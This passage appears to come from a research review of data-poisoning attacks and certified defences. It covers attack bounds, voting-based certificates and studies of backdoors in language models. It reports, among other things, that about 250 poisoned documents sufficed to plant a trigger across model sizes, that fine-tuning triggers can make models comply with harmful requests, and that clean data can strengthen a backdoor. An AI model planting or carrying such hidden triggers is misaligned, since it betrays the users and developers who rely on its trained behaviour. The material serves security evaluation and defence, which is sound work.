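| Digits 1 and 7 | 1.2% | 2.4 points | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| Digits 6 and 9 | 0.3% | 2.7 points | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| Adult (census records) | 21.5% | 3.2 points | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| Digits 4 and 9 | 4.3% | 6.6 points | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogs and fish | 0.8% | 7.9 points | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron emails | 2.9% | 31.9 points | 1.18 | 0.01 |
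| Enron without borderline emails | 0.2% | 33.1 points | 1.18 | 0.01 |

Accuracy on clean data is a poor predictor of vulnerability to poisoning. Performance dropped the most for the most accurate classifier in the table and hardly changed for the least accurate one.

Suya and colleagues acknowledge that this is a correlation, and the increases are lower bounds. They can calculate the true optimum only for data with a single feature, two bell-shaped classes and a classifier whose weight is 1 or −1. In that case, the best attack puts all its samples at the two ends of the permitted interval. Wider intervals favour the attacker and better-separated classes generally favour the defender, as in the table. An evaluator can calculate both ratios before running any attack. If they are low and the attack still does little damage, there is reason to suspect that the search missed a stronger attack.

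### How much poison a particular model requires

Lu and colleagues consider an attacker who wants training to produce a specific bad model $w$. Training can stop at $w$ only if the gradients of the clean and poisoned data cancel there. For logistic regression, each sample's gradient, multiplied by $w$, equals $-t/(1 + e^t)$, where $t = y\,w^\top x$. This never falls below −0.278, so there is a limit to how much each attack sample can cancel. If the clean samples average $c$ on the same scale, the attacker needs

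$$\varepsilon \ \ge\ \tau = \frac{c}{0.278}$$

Below this threshold, no samples of any kind can make training end at $w$.

Suppose that every clean sample has $x = 1$ and label +1, and that the model has no constant term. Any negative $w$ then misclassifies all of them. The attacker also labels her samples +1:

| Target $w$ | Samples needed, relative to clean data | Where they must lie |
|---|---|---|
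| −1 | 263% | −1.28 |
| −0.1 | 19% | −12.8 |
| −0.01 | 1.8% | −128 |

The three models make the same errors, but the attacker needs less than a hundredth as many samples for the last as for the first. A high threshold for one bad model therefore doesn't protect the system from others that are just as bad. The reduction depends on distant points, and restricting points to a box from −2 to 2 would force the attacker to add more than 50%.

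An attack can do a lot of damage without reaching its target. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the target model was 21.7 points less accurate than the clean model, and Lu and colleagues put the threshold for reaching it at 129% of the clean data. Adding only 3% poisoned data lowered accuracy by 13.7 points. For neural networks, they report the version of the threshold they found more indicative, though the version they can prove is about four times lower for ten classes.

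### Certificates from voting

Later certificates do not require convex losses because they change the learner. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (2021) divides the training data into many parts, trains a classifier on each and predicts the class with the most votes. Each added sample goes into only one part, so it can change at most one vote. If 900 of 1,200 classifiers classify an image as an 8 and 300 classify it as a 3, an attacker who adds 299 samples can at best make the vote 601 to 599, so the prediction remains an 8 whatever the samples contain. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) develops the approach further.

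The guarantee costs accuracy, because each classifier learns from little data. Lu and colleagues tested a vote of 1,200 classifiers on digits, with added samples equal to 0.8% of the clean data:

| Classifier | No defence: clean / attacked | Voting: clean / attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 92.4% / 84.1% | 91.3% / 86.7% |
| Three-layer network | 98.0% / 95.8% | 94.7% / 93.4% |

The accuracies under attack follow from the accuracy drops in the paper, assuming each drop is measured from the same system's clean accuracy. Voting helped logistic regression, but the network was more accurate under this attack without voting. A stronger attack could change the comparison, and only the voting system has a guarantee against one.

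### Fraction or number in language models

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of poison samples needed to plant a backdoor in a language model stays nearly constant as the training set grows. Bounds such as $U(w)$ suggest instead that large datasets are safer against an attacker with a fixed number of samples, because these bounds depend on the share of poison relative to clean data. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on 6 to 260 billion tokens (pieces of text about the length of a short word). The attacker wanted the model to produce gibberish when its input contained a trigger and to behave normally otherwise.

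With 250 poisoned documents, the attack succeeded at every model size, but 100 were not enough. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, which saw over 20 times as much clean data. A security evaluation curve plotted against the poisoning fraction would have made the largest model look far more vulnerable, although the attacker's effort was the same.

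Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern when they fine-tuned finished models to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. In a separate experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language. The team did not test whether backdoors from pretraining survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

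The poisoned documents followed a fixed recipe, and nobody searched for the most effective ones, so the study tested only a small part of a small $\Phi$. Its success with 250 documents is a lower bound on the attacker's power. Its failure with 100 is no evidence that 100 well-chosen documents would be harmless, especially as Muhamed and colleagues saw success rates from 3% to 80% with the number of poisoned examples fixed.

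*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cautions against extending the result to complex goals such as stealing data, or to frontier models, which are much larger. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) offers some evidence on harder goals by tracking backdoors in agent models through several stages of later training. At poisoning rates of 0.01% and 0.0005%, the backdoor worked on at most 1.4% of prompts after the last stage. Each setting had only one random seed. On a corpus of fixed size, a lower rate also means less poison, so these runs can't separate the effect of the poisoning rate from the effect of the total amount of poison.

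For damage to a model's general quality, the fraction does seem to matter. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained matched pairs of clean and poisoned language models and compared their perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. The relative increase roughly followed

$$\Delta \approx C\varepsilon^a$$

where $\varepsilon$ is here the share of poison in the training data. If $C$ and $a$ stay the same, ten times as much clean data with the same amount of poison reduces the damage by a factor of about $10^a$. Halder and colleagues prove that $a$ is generally 2 when the training loss changes smoothly with the share of poison. The learner that reports a mean behaves this way, since its shift is proportional to the poisoning fraction and its squared error to the fraction's square. The exponents they measured for language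 models were not whole numbers, and they changed with model size and training time. Their poison was random, so the law doesn't describe an optimal attack.

The difference may be because ordinary text almost never contains the trigger, so more of it does little to contradict the backdoor. Clean data can even help the attacker. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, fine-tuned a language model on 5,000 poisoned examples, and the backdoor never worked. After they added 100,000 clean examples of the same kind, it worked on 72% of prompts with the trigger. When they held the dataset at 30,000 examples and varied the poisoned share, the success rate peaked at 59% with 30% poison and was zero when all the data was poisoned.

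They suggest that a model needs both clean and triggered examples of the same task. If every example has the trigger, the model has no basis for linking the unwanted behaviour to the trigger rather than to the task.

This fall is consistent with the rule that a larger $\Phi$ can't weaken the best attack, because an attacker who is allowed to poison everything can choose to poison only 30%. But an evaluator who tests suspicious data on its own could miss a backdoor completely, so a test needs to use the real mixture of data.

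### Attackers who don't optimise

Real attackers may never solve an optimisation problem, and those on record seem not to have done so. They also face practical obstacles that $\Phi$ may ignore. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates that an attacker would have to try 100,000 to a million web pages to get 250 documents into a language model's training data. Paudice and colleagues assume perfect knowledge in their tests but call that assumption unrealistic in practice.

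A worst-case test doesn't have to predict what attackers will do. If a real attacker's samples belong to $\Phi$ and the objective measures the harm she causes, she can't exceed the maximum, however she chose them. Tests based on expected behaviour have gone wrong before. Biggio and Roli recall that the developers of a malware detector for PDF files, who thought its non-linear model made it robust, tried to evade it in 2013 and succeeded with only 0.025% of malicious files. Gradient-based attacks designed for such models later evaded detectors of this kind. These were evasion attacks, but a poisoning test that uses a poorly matched attack can mislead in the same way.

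The reply is a strong answer to the point about optimisation if the evaluator has a certified bound or at least a thorough search. A weak search can miss damage that an unsophisticated attacker would cause, as when random label flips did more harm than optimised samples once a filter was in place. Even with a thorough search, a defence that lowers everyday accuracy may not be worth having if only an implausibly powerful attacker could do the damage it prevents. The evaluator can address this by basing $\Phi$ on what outsiders could really submit, while still assuming that they choose their samples as well as possible.

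The reply is much weaker if the attacker has a different goal, because the maximum of one objective doesn't limit another. Suya and colleagues say that attacks on particular samples or groups may be more realistic than the indiscriminate attacks they study. A certificate for the overall error rate gives such groups only limited protection. If the overall rate can't exceed 7%, a group that makes up 10% of the data could still have an error rate of 70%, and a group that makes up 7% could be misclassified entirely. The certificate gives no protection against a backdoor, because the data it covers contains no inputs with the trigger.
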